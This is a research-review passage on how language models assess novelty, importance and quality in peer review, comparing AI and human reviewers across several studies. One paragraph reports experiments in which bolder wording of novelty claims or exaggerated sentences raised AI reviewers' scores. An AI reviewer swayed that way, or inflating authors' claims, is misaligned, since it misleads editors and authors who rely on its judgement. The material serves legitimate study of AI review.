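Phan and colleagues work through an example with three comments on one paper. One reviewer called the method incremental and mostly borrowed, another called it novel, and a third called it novel but noted that similar ideas existed. With equal weights, the scores are:

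| Comment | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | −2, +2, +2 | 0.667 |
| Novel | −2, +2, +2 | 0.667 |
| Novel, but similar ideas exist | +2, +2, +2 | 2 |

The mean is 1.111, so the novelty score is 3.111/4, or 0.778.

This example shows a weakness in the method, since the first two comments contradict each other but get the same score. Both got −2 because one of the three earlier papers was off-topic, and the scale scores a lack of support the same as a contradiction. The +2 scores are also odd. The model counted one earlier paper as support for the "novel" comment because that paper presented a novel framework of its own. But an earlier paper with a similar idea is, if anything, evidence that the later one is not new.

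The model read the abstract and introduction of the new paper, but only the titles and abstracts of the earlier ones. If Moreau had tested the method on hospital records as a side experiment and left it out of the abstract, the model could not have found that experiment.

### Why one AI reviewer beat the human baseline

The table gives the novelty scores for each conference and their average. Each paper's human score is based on all its reviews together.

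| Reviewer | ICLR 2026 | ICML 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 0.831 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.854 |
| TreeReview | 0.813 | 0.808 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Human reviewers | 0.764 | 0.833 | 0.814 | 0.802 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.815 | 0.800 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.793 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.789 |
| DeepReview | 0.737 | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.769 |

SEA scored significantly higher than the human reviewers at all three conferences. TreeReview's average was also slightly higher than the human reviewers', but the difference was significant only at ICLR.

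Phan and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't show that a paper is new, or that the AI reviewer judges novelty as well as a person. SEA called the work novel in 83% of its comments on novelty, while human reviewers did so in 62% of theirs. Praise for novelty scored higher than criticism for both human and AI reviewers. Phan and colleagues explain that praise tends to pass when the search finds no close match, whereas criticism needs a specific earlier paper to support it.

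A reviewer can therefore raise its score by praising more often. If praise scored 0.9 on average and all other comments 0.6, a reviewer that praised novelty in 83% of its comments would score 0.85, and one that did so in 62% would score 0.79. That gap is about the size of SEA's actual lead, even though the two hypothetical reviewers are equally good at each kind of comment. DeepReview had the lowest score and was also the most sceptical, calling the work novel in only 41% of its comments.

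The novelty scores of human reviews were significantly higher, by 0.051, for accepted papers than for rejected ones, but none of the five AI reviewers showed a significant difference. Phan and colleagues see this as a sign that AI reviewers apply much the same standard whatever the quality of the paper. They may be right, but the comparison favours human reviewers, because the conferences used their reviews in deciding which papers to accept.

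All five AI reviewers used small open-weight models, so the results say little about what the strongest current models could do.

### Agreement when everyone sees the same evidence

Phan and colleagues also asked 15 experienced researchers to repeat the model's scoring on 25 papers. Their agreement with the model (kappa) was 0.69 for identifying which aspect of a paper a comment was about, such as methods or clarity, but only 0.33 for novelty scores.

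The researchers and the model received the same comments and the same retrieved papers, so a missed paper can't explain the low agreement. They disagreed about whether the earlier work supported the comment, which requires comparing papers and deciding how large a difference matters. The two kappas are not perfectly comparable, since one is for four unordered topics and the other for a five-point scale. But kappa was also 0.33 for whether a flaw was critical or minor, which is another question of degree.

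Phan and colleagues seem generous in describing the disagreements as minor boundary cases on the grounds that 75.7% of the novelty scores were within one point of each other. About a quarter differed by at least two points, which is the distance between "supports the comment" and "too vague to verify". Two people choosing scores at random from the scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

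Low agreement between experts and a model would matter less if experts disagreed just as much among themselves. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) measures both kinds of agreement, though for research questions rather than finished papers. Two experts and two model judges (language models that score other models' output) assessed 50 samples for how non-obvious the model-generated questions were. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the samples and the model judges on 52%, but an expert and a model judge agreed on as few as 22%. Random choices would have agreed about a third of the time, because each comparison had three possible outcomes.

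The model judges were consistent, but apparently they were not judging the same thing as the experts. They gave the generated questions high novelty scores, while the experts found many of them narrow and too close to the papers they were based on. The researchers suggest that model judges may reward wording about gaps in the literature and miss deeper aspects of novelty. Such wording is common in papers. An introduction that says "no previous work has examined clinical text" could lead a model to call the paper new even if the claim is false, and agreement between two models would not reveal the mistake.

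### Whether models mention novelty at all

A model may also leave novelty out of its review. Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Blind Spots*, had eight models review nearly 700 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024. The prompt asked for strengths, weaknesses and a recommendation, but did not mention novelty. The researchers used another model to label each point by topic, then compared the topics with those of the human reviewers.

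The models concentrated on validity, meaning whether the methods and experiments were sound. They rarely criticised a paper for lacking novelty, although human reviewers often did. The average F1 score for raising the same topic about the same paper was 0.77 for validity, but 0.13 for novelty as a weakness. All eight models showed the same pattern, regardless of size.

These scores measure only whether a model and the human reviewers raised the same topic. Two reviews can criticise a paper's novelty for different reasons, and one of them may be wrong. The models also had no search tool, so leaving out earlier work was arguably better than guessing.

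Shin and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on reviews of 582 papers. The fine-tuned model criticised novelty about as often as human reviewers did, and its overall balance of topics became the closest to theirs. But when they compared reviews paper by paper, its overall F1 score was 0.306, down from 0.348 for the ordinary version. It had learned how often reviewers raise each topic, but was no better at matching comments to the right papers.

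The models in that study are old, and a different prompt might have produced more comments on novelty. PRISM's newer data still show the same tendency, but it is weaker. About 11% of the evidence in human reviews concerned novelty and related work, compared with 6% to 9% for four of the AI reviewers. TreeReview was the exception, at 13%.

### What models write when they have to comment

An annotation template can prevent this kind of omission by including a field for novelty. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NovBench*, tested what models write when they must comment on it. They took 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing, and extracted the sentences in each introduction that described what was new. From these, 19 models had to write positive, neutral and negative comments on the paper's novelty. Wu and colleagues scored the comments automatically, including on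 these three measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (1 to 5) | The model's comments and the authors' own description | 3.70 |
| Coverage (0 to 1) | The share of the reviewers' points that a model's comment closely resembles | 0.27 |
| Correctness (0 to 1) | The balance of positive, neutral and negative comments from the model and the reviewers | 0.72 |

The coverage score means that even the best model matched only about a quarter of the reviewers' points. It is hard to judge how bad this is without knowing what share of one reviewer's points another reviewer would match.

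"Correctness" is a misleading name for this score. Suppose 70% of the reviewers' comments are positive, 10% neutral and 20% negative, while the model's are 60%, 30% and 10%. The differences add up to 40 percentage points, and the score is 1 minus half of that, or 0.80. The model would get the same score if it praised what the reviewers criticised, as long as the proportions stayed the same.

The relevance score has a similar problem. GPT-4o scored highest, at 3.70, while the human reviewers' comments scored only 2.79. Wu and colleagues explain that reviewers draw on their knowledge of the field and don't closely repeat the introduction. A high score may therefore mean that a model has understood the authors' claims, or that it has only restated them.

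Surprisingly, giving the models retrieved material lowered relevance scores for 17 of the 19. Wu and colleagues suggest that the material misled them, but a model that discusses other papers will repeat the introduction less, so its relevance score could fall even if its assessment improved. The drop in coverage for 14 of the models is better evidence that retrieval did some harm. A model needs to work out how earlier papers bear on the claim, not just find them.

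The models also differed in how critical they were. GPT-4o wrote fewer negative comments than the reviewers and more neutral ones. SEA-S, a model fine-tuned on peer reviews, wrote considerably more negative comments, and Wu and colleagues warn that it may have invented some of the problems. But in PRISM, the closely related SEA system praised novelty more often than people did. The instructions may explain some of this difference, because *NovBench* required models to sort their comments under positive, neutral and negative headings, and a model given a negative heading will usually write something under it.

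*NovBench* has other limits. It gave the models only the authors' claims, not the whole papers, and the conference had accepted most of the papers with available reviews. It also scored the models against reviewers' comments that nobody had checked against earlier work, so a model could lose points for disagreeing with a reviewer who was wrong.

### A checkable version of claim 5

A note can avoid some of these problems by reporting the search instead of just the verdict. Claim 5 might become: "A search of PubMed and Semantic Scholar on 3 March 2026 found no earlier test of a retrieval method on doctors' notes. The closest paper was Moreau (2022), which used X-ray reports."

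Most of this is factual. A checker can repeat the search, look up Moreau's paper and see which documents it used. A reader who thinks X-ray reports are clinical text can reject the word "first" without searching for the earlier paper.

The model should name the closest paper even when it finds no earlier work that disproves the claim of novelty. If that paper is from an unrelated field, such as image processing, the search probably failed. An expert in the field will also often notice when a better-known paper is missing.

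## Judging whether a paper matters

No record can settle claim 6 of the example, that the paper is an important advance, because importance depends partly on what people in a field are trying to achieve. Hospital staff who want to search their own records may find the invented paper very useful, while researchers who study retrieval may see a familiar method applied to new data. Importance also depends on what happens later. In five years, the paper will look important if other groups have built on the method, but not if a general-purpose model soon made it unnecessary. Readers also have different standards, since "important" can mean one of the year's best papers or just one worth reading.

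Citation counts may not settle whether a paper matters, even years later. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, compared them with reviewers' scores for 414 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2014. After seven years, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together exactly.) All of these papers had scored fairly well, so there was little variation in scores to compare with citations. But the reviewers had also said whether each paper might have a major impact, and the correlation between those answers and citations was only 0.16.

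Reviewers were somewhat better at recognising weak papers. For 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.22. But one rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The reviewers may have misjudged it, or citations may be a poor measure of importance, since they don't reflect a paper's use in industry or public policy.

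### How often two committees agree

As chairs of NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence had two separate committees each review the same tenth of the submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat in 2021, when NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers. The results were almost the same. The kappas below are calculated from the published counts.

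| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The committees agreed on about three quarters of the papers, mainly because both rejected most of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding, which is closer to claim 6. In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other set chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choices would have had about one in common, and kappa was 0.08. The two 2014 committees' answers about impact had a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their overall scores.

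Some of this disagreement was about facts. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the reviews to explain the split decisions, some cases involved an incorrect proof or a similar earlier paper that only one committee had noticed. In others, experts disagreed about how valuable the work was. The most common answer, at 48%, was that the paper was borderline. Respondents said the other committee had been right in only 7% of answers.

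Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for how harsh each reviewer was, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. So a model that disagrees with one expert about importance hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Scoring research quality

Many tests of whether models can judge research use the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of university research. Experts rate each article from one star ("nationally recognised") to four ("world leading") for its combined originality, significance and rigour. Only department averages are public, so researchers often give each article its department's average, as *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) explains. This tends to weaken the correlations with models' scores, because good departments also publish weaker papers.

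How well models match experts depends a good deal on what they score. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), models' scores for grant proposals had an average correlation of 0.22 with experts' scores. The best model reached 0.33, about 56% of the correlation between human reviewers.

The results were much better for the statements that departments write about their own research environments. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, Thelwall (2025) used ChatGPT 4o-mini and found correlations above 0.7 in 14 of 34 fields. In one field where Thelwall compared several models, the newer ChatGPT 5 reached 0.81, against 0.68 for 4o-mini. Thelwall still doubts that these correlations are high enough to hand the task over to a model.

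*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Gemini scores for 58 individual articles with private ratings by the university department that produced them. Researchers rarely have access to such ratings. The scores correlated moderately and positively with the ratings. But the models did about as well with only the title and abstract as with the full text, so Langfeldt and colleagues call the scores a guess rather than an evaluation. The abstract may be enough because, in a published paper, it summarises value that peer reviewers have already confirmed.

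More reasoning doesn't seem to help models judge a paper from its abstract. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025) tested models on 2,780 articles in health and the life sciences. Models that reason step by step before answering had no clear advantage, perhaps because an abstract contains too little to reason about.

All of these scores are for overall quality, and a careful study of a minor question can deserve a high score. They are therefore only indirect evidence about claim 6.

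### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Several studies show that models seldom give very low or very high scores. Langfeldt and colleagues asked for 30 scores per article. When Gemini 2.0 Flash read the PDFs, 95.2% of its 1,740 answers were three stars. ChatGPT's scores varied more, but when it had the full text, no article averaged below 2.89. In Thelwall and Mohammadi's study, the models gave no one-star scores. Adding an example of a one-star article to the prompt generally didn't lower the average score.

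A three-star score from such a model means very little by itself. The scores are more useful for ranking a set of papers.

Newer models also avoid the ends of the rating scale. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100 of these, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, and the researchers matched the groups by topic. The scale ran from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Human reviewers used both ends, but none of the models gave a 0 or a 10.

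| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers significantly higher than rejected ones. None of them separated talks from posters, although the human ratings did.

This comparison favours the human reviewers in two ways. As in the PRISM study, their ratings had influenced the conference's decisions. Each human figure is also an average over several reviewers, so it can take values such as 5.33 or 6.5, while each model gave a single rating in steps of two. At NeurIPS, a second human committee hardly reproduced the first one's choice of talks and spotlights either. A better test would compare the models with reviewers who had no part in the decision.

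Explanations for why models avoid the extremes are still conjecture. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that models may give high scores as encouragement, because people often ask them for help with their own writing. They also suggest that models rely on what a paper's authors write about its importance.

### Adopting and enlarging the authors' claims

Authors rarely write that their results matter only locally. In one of Langfeldt and colleagues' cases, the human reviewers thought the findings might be useful where the study took place, but not elsewhere. Gemini credited the same paper with "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue".

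Experiments confirm that a paper's wording affects the score a model gives it. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 120 papers without changing the scientific content. More cautious claims of novelty lowered AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.35 points and bolder ones raised them by 0.19, while changes in vocabulary and sentence structure made almost no difference. In a much smaller test, *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports that adding exaggerated sentences to one paper raised its average score from 85.8 to 88.4 over five runs. Neither result shows that wording influences people less than models, or that it is the reason models give so few low scores.

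A model can also state a claim more broadly than the paper does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped a limit on who or what it applied to, used the present tense for a past result, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that two doses of a diabetes drug improved young people's blood sugar control over 26 weeks, compared with a placebo. A model's summary called the drug effective and safe for young people with the disease.

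Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table gives the number of summaries of those abstracts that had one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in language models' summaries as in summaries written by medical experts. Asking the models for accuracy made three of the four worse.

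These models are old, and some of the changes are harmless. "Was associated with" and "is associated with" often mean much the same to a reader. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't ask the models how important the papers were, so their study doesn't test whether a model that turns "in these two hospitals" into "in hospitals" will overrate a paper, though that is plausible.

### Rewarding polished prose

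In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in which models wrote and reviewed papers. One system wrote a competing paper from the keywords of each of 100 human-written ICLR submissions, and another system reviewed both the submissions and the competing papers.

| | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Papers accepted | 49% | 78% |
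| Higher score of the two papers on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

In the 15 pairs where the AI reviewer had most strongly favoured the model-written paper, human judges preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the model-written one 33.3% of the time.

The prose may not be the reason for the high scores, though. To save time, the writing system predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, and predicted results can be tidier than real ones. The human check was also small, and it covered the pairs where the AI reviewer was most likely to be wrong.

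A second experiment, by Li, Gu and colleagues, avoided the problem of invented results by having a model rephrase human-written papers while keeping the content. With 40% of the text rephrased, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This shows that polishing by a model can raise a paper's score, but the reason is less clear. Li, Wang and colleagues found that vocabulary and sentence structure hardly mattered by themselves. Both results could be right if a model that polishes a paper also makes its claims sound stronger, but neither study tested this.

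Li, Gu and colleagues also found signs of a bias against certain topics. Human-written papers with more negative words in their abstracts, typically papers about risks, bias or attacks, got lower scores. After five rounds of revision, 5% of the human-written papers were still not accepted. The real reviewers of those papers had given them about 5 out of 10, and ICLR had accepted one of them. This evidence is a correlation in a small sample, so it is weaker than the evidence from the polishing experiment.

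### Knowledge of the subfield

Specialists know which problems their colleagues care about, and that knowledge may not be in the paper. Langfeldt and colleagues read human and model reviews of 15 articles and observed that the models treated every topic as important and interesting. The models commented on general matters such as sample size and clarity, while the human reviewers more often raised points specific to the article or its field.

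Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, looked for a similar difference in reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They separated weaknesses in a paper's contribution, framing or significance from more local ones, such as a missing detail or a procedural flaw. For 600 of the papers, they also gave the model, Gemma 3 27B, an "expert" prompt that stressed the importance of the problem and the contribution to the field.

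| | Human reviewers | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in contribution, framing or significance | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Depth of argument, from 1 to 5 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Questions that guide the authors' revision | 44% | 36% | 31% |

The expert prompt only slightly changed what the model criticised, but it made the model's arguments much more elaborate. A reader could easily mistake this elaboration for better judgement.

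Gemma also labelled the comments, and its labels agreed only moderately with human ones (a kappa of 0.54 for the first row). When Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second model, most of the differences between human and AI reviews remained. The figures don't show whether the criticisms were correct, and the idea that missing knowledge caused the difference is still conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving a model a specialist's account of the subfield's open problems and checking whether its judgements move closer to those of other specialists.

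### Asking the same model again

Asking a model the same question several times exposes many invented references, but it is less useful for checking ratings. A scale has only a few values, so a model can repeat the same rating whether or not it is right. Gemini's three-star scores, for example, were extremely consistent for both good and bad articles.

Averaging repeated scores helps to some extent. In all 16 of Thelwall and Mohammadi's comparisons, the average of five scores correlated better with the expert scores than a single score did. This is partly because averaging breaks ties. Two articles that both get three stars in a single run might average 3.0 and 3.4 over five runs.

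The improvement has a limit, however. Suppose the right answer is the average rating that a large panel of specialists would give, and a model rates each paper n times. Its errors have variance s², and the errors in any two ratings of the same paper have a correlation of c. To find the variance of the average, add the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to cs², and divide by n². The result simplifies to

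s²(c + (1 − c)/n)

With c = 0.6 and n = 5, the variance of the average rating is s²(0.6 + 0.4/5), or 0.68s². Averaging five ratings therefore removes only 32% of the variance, while averaging five independent ones would remove 80%. Even with a thousand ratings at c = 0.6, just over 60% would remain.

Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the ratings share. If the model rates every paper half a point too high, the average will also be half a point too high. With that bias and s² = 1, the mean squared error (the variance plus the square of the bias) falls from 1.25 for one rating to 0.93 for five. A bias that is the same for every paper leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that favours boldly worded papers can distort it.

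The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, but there are signs that repeated judgements have a lot in common. In Langfeldt and colleagues' study, the 30 reports that each model wrote on an article were nearly identical in content, with average similarity scores between 0.91 and 0.97 out of 1. When Peters and Chin-Yee repeated their tests, they found no significant change in how often models overgeneralised.

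Changing the prompt between runs may reduce the correlation. When Thelwall and Mohammadi varied the examples in the prompt, they got a wider range of scores for each article, which they suggest may make averaging more useful. Using several models could also help if they make different errors. But in the study of grant proposals, the models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.34) than with the experts' scores (0.22), and AI reviewers' comments also overlap.

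### Could a model be a steadier judge than one person?

When only one opinion is available, a model with correlated errors could still be a better judge than a human reviewer, if its errors were smaller than the reviewer's. About half of a NeurIPS reviewer's score was personal opinion, so an author's chances depended heavily on who reviewed the paper. A model would apply much the same standard to every paper.

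A consistent judge can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose the papers with the most references. They add that if some errors are unavoidable, it may be better for them to be inconsistent, so that the same type of paper isn't rejected every time. If every conference used the same model, and it undervalued a topic, researchers working on that topic would be at a disadvantage at every conference.

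The available evidence doesn't settle the question. *LLM-REVal* tested its AI reviewer on 50 rejected papers with scores from 1 to 4 and 50 accepted ones with scores from 6 to 9. The AI reviewer had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores, compared with 0.55 between the two NeurIPS committees, but leaving out borderline papers makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

A proper test would need papers, including borderline ones, that two independent panels had reviewed. Researchers could compare how well the model's score and a single first-panel reviewer's score predicted the second panel's average. Both sets of reviews for the accepted papers in the 2021 experiment are public, but current models may have seen them in training, so the test would need new papers. The researchers would also have to compare errors by topic and by how boldly the papers were written, because a model could be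 more accurate than a single reviewer on average and still mark down the same kind of paper every time.

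## Systems measured on both facts and judgements

Most of the studies so far measured either facts or judgements, and they used different models, papers and tools. If one model invents a tenth of its references and another disagrees with experts about importance, the difference may come from the models as much as from the tasks. Measuring both kinds of error in one system avoids this problem. SciLitBench did this for extraction and found that the same models copied publication years well but missed most limitations. Two larger studies from 2026 did it for peer review.

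### The AAAI-26 pilot

In autumn 2025 the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI-written review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its results. Producing all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. They contained no scores or recommendations to accept or reject.

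GPT-5 wrote each review in stages. In five of them, it examined the paper's story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supports the main claim), its presentation, its evaluations, its correctness and its significance. The model could run code when it examined evaluations and correctness, and search the web when it examined significance. It then wrote a draft, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims and incomplete citations, and revised it.

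The model was told to use only published work from leading venues in its search and to ignore preprints. This makes citations more reliable but novelty harder to judge, because the closest earlier paper may have been a preprint.

### One wrong detail in 1,356 citations

Biswas and colleagues took a random sample of 100 reviews, which contained 1,356 citations, and ran them through a citation checker from the company GPTZero. The tool matched 1,346 citations to published work, marked eight as uncertain and labelled two as fake. The researchers looked up those ten by hand. All eight uncertain citations were correct. One of the "fake" ones was a correct citation to a technical manual, which the tool isn't designed to recognise. The other named a real paper with the right title and authors but the wrong venue.

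The only confirmed error was therefore one wrong venue, a rate of 0.07%, and none of the works was invented. By contrast, the newest models in the study by Topaz and colleagues fabricated about a third of their references when they worked from memory. Those models had a harder task, because they had to supply one particular missing reference, while GPT-5 could choose which papers to cite and may have taken some citations straight from the reference list of the paper under review. Even so, fabricated references had almost disappeared with a search tool and a checking stage.

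Nobody checked by hand the 1,346 citations that the tool accepted, or whether the cited works supported what the reviews said about them.

### What readers thought of the reviews

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one AI or human review. They rated their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews had the better average on six of the nine criteria that applied to both kinds of review. Their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). But respondents also thought the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), make technical errors of their own (by 0.22) and give wrong or unhelpful suggestions (by 0.11).

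Biswas and colleagues sorted the 320 usable written comments by theme with the help of GPT-5.4. The most frequent criticism of the pilot was that the reviews often misjudged a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Other common complaints were nitpicking, length, misreadings and a shallow understanding of the field.

The ratings appear to contradict the most frequent complaint. One survey statement was that the review "accurately conveyed the significance and impact" of the paper. By elimination, the AI reviews seem to have done better on this criterion too, though by a smaller margin than on the other five where they did better.

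Both results can be true. The ratings compare AI reviews with human ones, so the AI reviews could be poor at this and still be rated higher. Dissatisfied people are also more likely to write a comment, as Biswas and colleagues point out. And the statement doesn't cover whether the review *judged* significance well. A transcript of the reviewers' questionnaire in Joanne's forum thread, *AAAI First to Pilots AI-Assisted Peer Review, Stirring Global Academia*, contains no separate question about that. A review that accurately repeats the authors' account of why their work matters could get the top rating, particularly from the authors.

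Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, and the mix of respondents differed between the two kinds of review, which complicates comparing the averages. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Suppose authors gave every review 0 and committee members gave every review 0.5, whether a human or an AI wrote it. The AI reviews would average 0.36 and the human ones 0.17, a lead of nearly 0.2 with no difference in quality. An effect of that size couldn't explain a lead of 0.67, but it could matter for the smaller leads.

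Respondents also knew which reviews were AI-written. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*, which tests different ways for reviewers to work with a language model, avoids this by having area chairs assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers produced them.

### Catching planted flaws

To measure what the system misses, Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS, named after the five stages. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had GPT-5.4 plant 783 flaws, one at a time, by editing the source text. The system then reviewed each altered paper, and a model judge decided whether the review explicitly identified the flaw. Two people checked 40 of the judge's decisions and agreed that 39 were right.

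For each type of flaw, the table compares the final reviews with those from a single prompt and with the stage meant to catch that flaw. The last column comes from a separate check, in which two people judged whether 35 of the planted flaws were each serious enough to raise in a review.

| Type of flaw | Single prompt | Matching stage | Final review | Flaws both people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
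| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% | 3 of 7 |

The system caught 76% of the correctness flaws and 45% of the significance flaws. The 55% of significance flaws it missed can't be compared with the 0.07% of citations that were wrong, because missing a flaw is a different error from inventing a statement. The benchmark also doesn't count false criticisms, so a system that criticised everything would do well on it.

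The gap between 76% and 45% may also be due as much to the flaws as to the system. Both people accepted only three of the seven significance flaws they checked. If the same share held for all 154, an ideal reviewer who raised every serious flaw and ignored the trivial ones would score 43%, slightly below the system's 45%. Seven flaws are too few to establish that share, and the system was clearly not ignoring trivial flaws everywhere, since it caught 57% of the presentation flaws, which did just as badly in the check. But the gap is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it first appears. Even planting a convincing flaw in a paper's significance is hard, whereas making an equation wrong is fairly easy.

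One result does suggest a problem of judgement. The stage for significance caught 53% of significance flaws, but the final review mentioned only 45%. For the other four types of flaw, the final review caught at least as many as the matching stage. So in some cases the system found a significance flaw but, when selecting what to put in the review, left it out or made it too vague to recognise.

### Rating criticisms one at a time

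Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured facts and judgements on the same statements. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The papers came from *Nature* and related journals and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each AI reviewer could open the paper's files, run its code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites, where it might have found the published paper or its reviews.

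For each criticism, a scientist in the field answered up to three questions:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? If there was any doubt, the scientist had to answer no.
2. If it is correct, is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, is there enough evidence for it?

Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, significant and well supported. After rating the criticisms of a paper, the scientist also chose its best and worst human reviews. The table gives the number of ratings at each step, so a criticism that two scientists rated counts twice.

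| | Best human | Worst human | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1,139 | 833 | 442 | 475 | 460 |
| Correct | 1,066 | 716 | 384 | 402 | 380 |
| Correct and significant | 570 | 272 | 260 | 261 | 249 |
| Fully positive | 544 | 244 | 259 | 260 | 236 |
| Fully positive, share of ratings | 48% | 29% | 59% | 55% | 51% |

When each paper counts equally, the best human reviewers were correct 92.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2, 83.7% for Claude and 81.9% for Gemini. But about two thirds of the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were significant, against just over half of the best human's. GPT-5.2's share of fully positive criticisms was higher than the best human's by a statistically significant margin, while Claude and Gemini did not differ statistically from the best human.

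The order of the questions affects the result because only correct criticisms are rated for significance. Suppose an AI reviewer says that the model in the invented paper was tested on records also used to train it. This would undermine the 71.4% accuracy figure if true, but if it is false, it counts against the reviewer's correctness and is left out of the significance average. A reviewer who made many bold accusations could therefore score well on significance as long as some of them were true. Dividing the number of criticisms rated both correct and significant by all ratings removes this advantage. The AI reviewers still led on that measure, with 54% to 59% compared with 50% for the best human.

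The instructions probably explain part of the lead. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to raise at most five points, all significant, and fewer if the paper had fewer serious problems. Journal reviewers had no limit, and many list small corrections to help the authors. A human who makes three serious points and six small ones scores 33% on significance, while an AI reviewer that makes the same three and one small one scores 75%. The limit therefore helps the AI reviewers on rates like these, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for them.

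However, the best human review contained more correct and significant criticisms, averaging about 5.2 to GPT-5.2's 2.4 across the 109 sets of ratings the scientists completed. An editor who wants a short list with few incorrect or minor criticisms might prefer GPT-5.2, but an author who wants to know everything that is seriously wrong would learn more from the best human review.

### How far the scientists agreed

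Two scientists independently rated 27 of the papers. They agreed far more on correctness than on significance by Gwet's AC1, but kappa gave a different result.

| Question | Criticisms by | Raw agreement | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | All reviewers | 85.8% | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Significant? | All reviewers | 59.9% | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Correct? | AI reviewers | 87.6% | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Significant? | AI reviewers | 59.3% | 0.45 | 0.22 |
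| Correct? | Human reviewers | 84.7% | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Significant? | Human reviewers | 60.2% | 0.43 | 0.34 |

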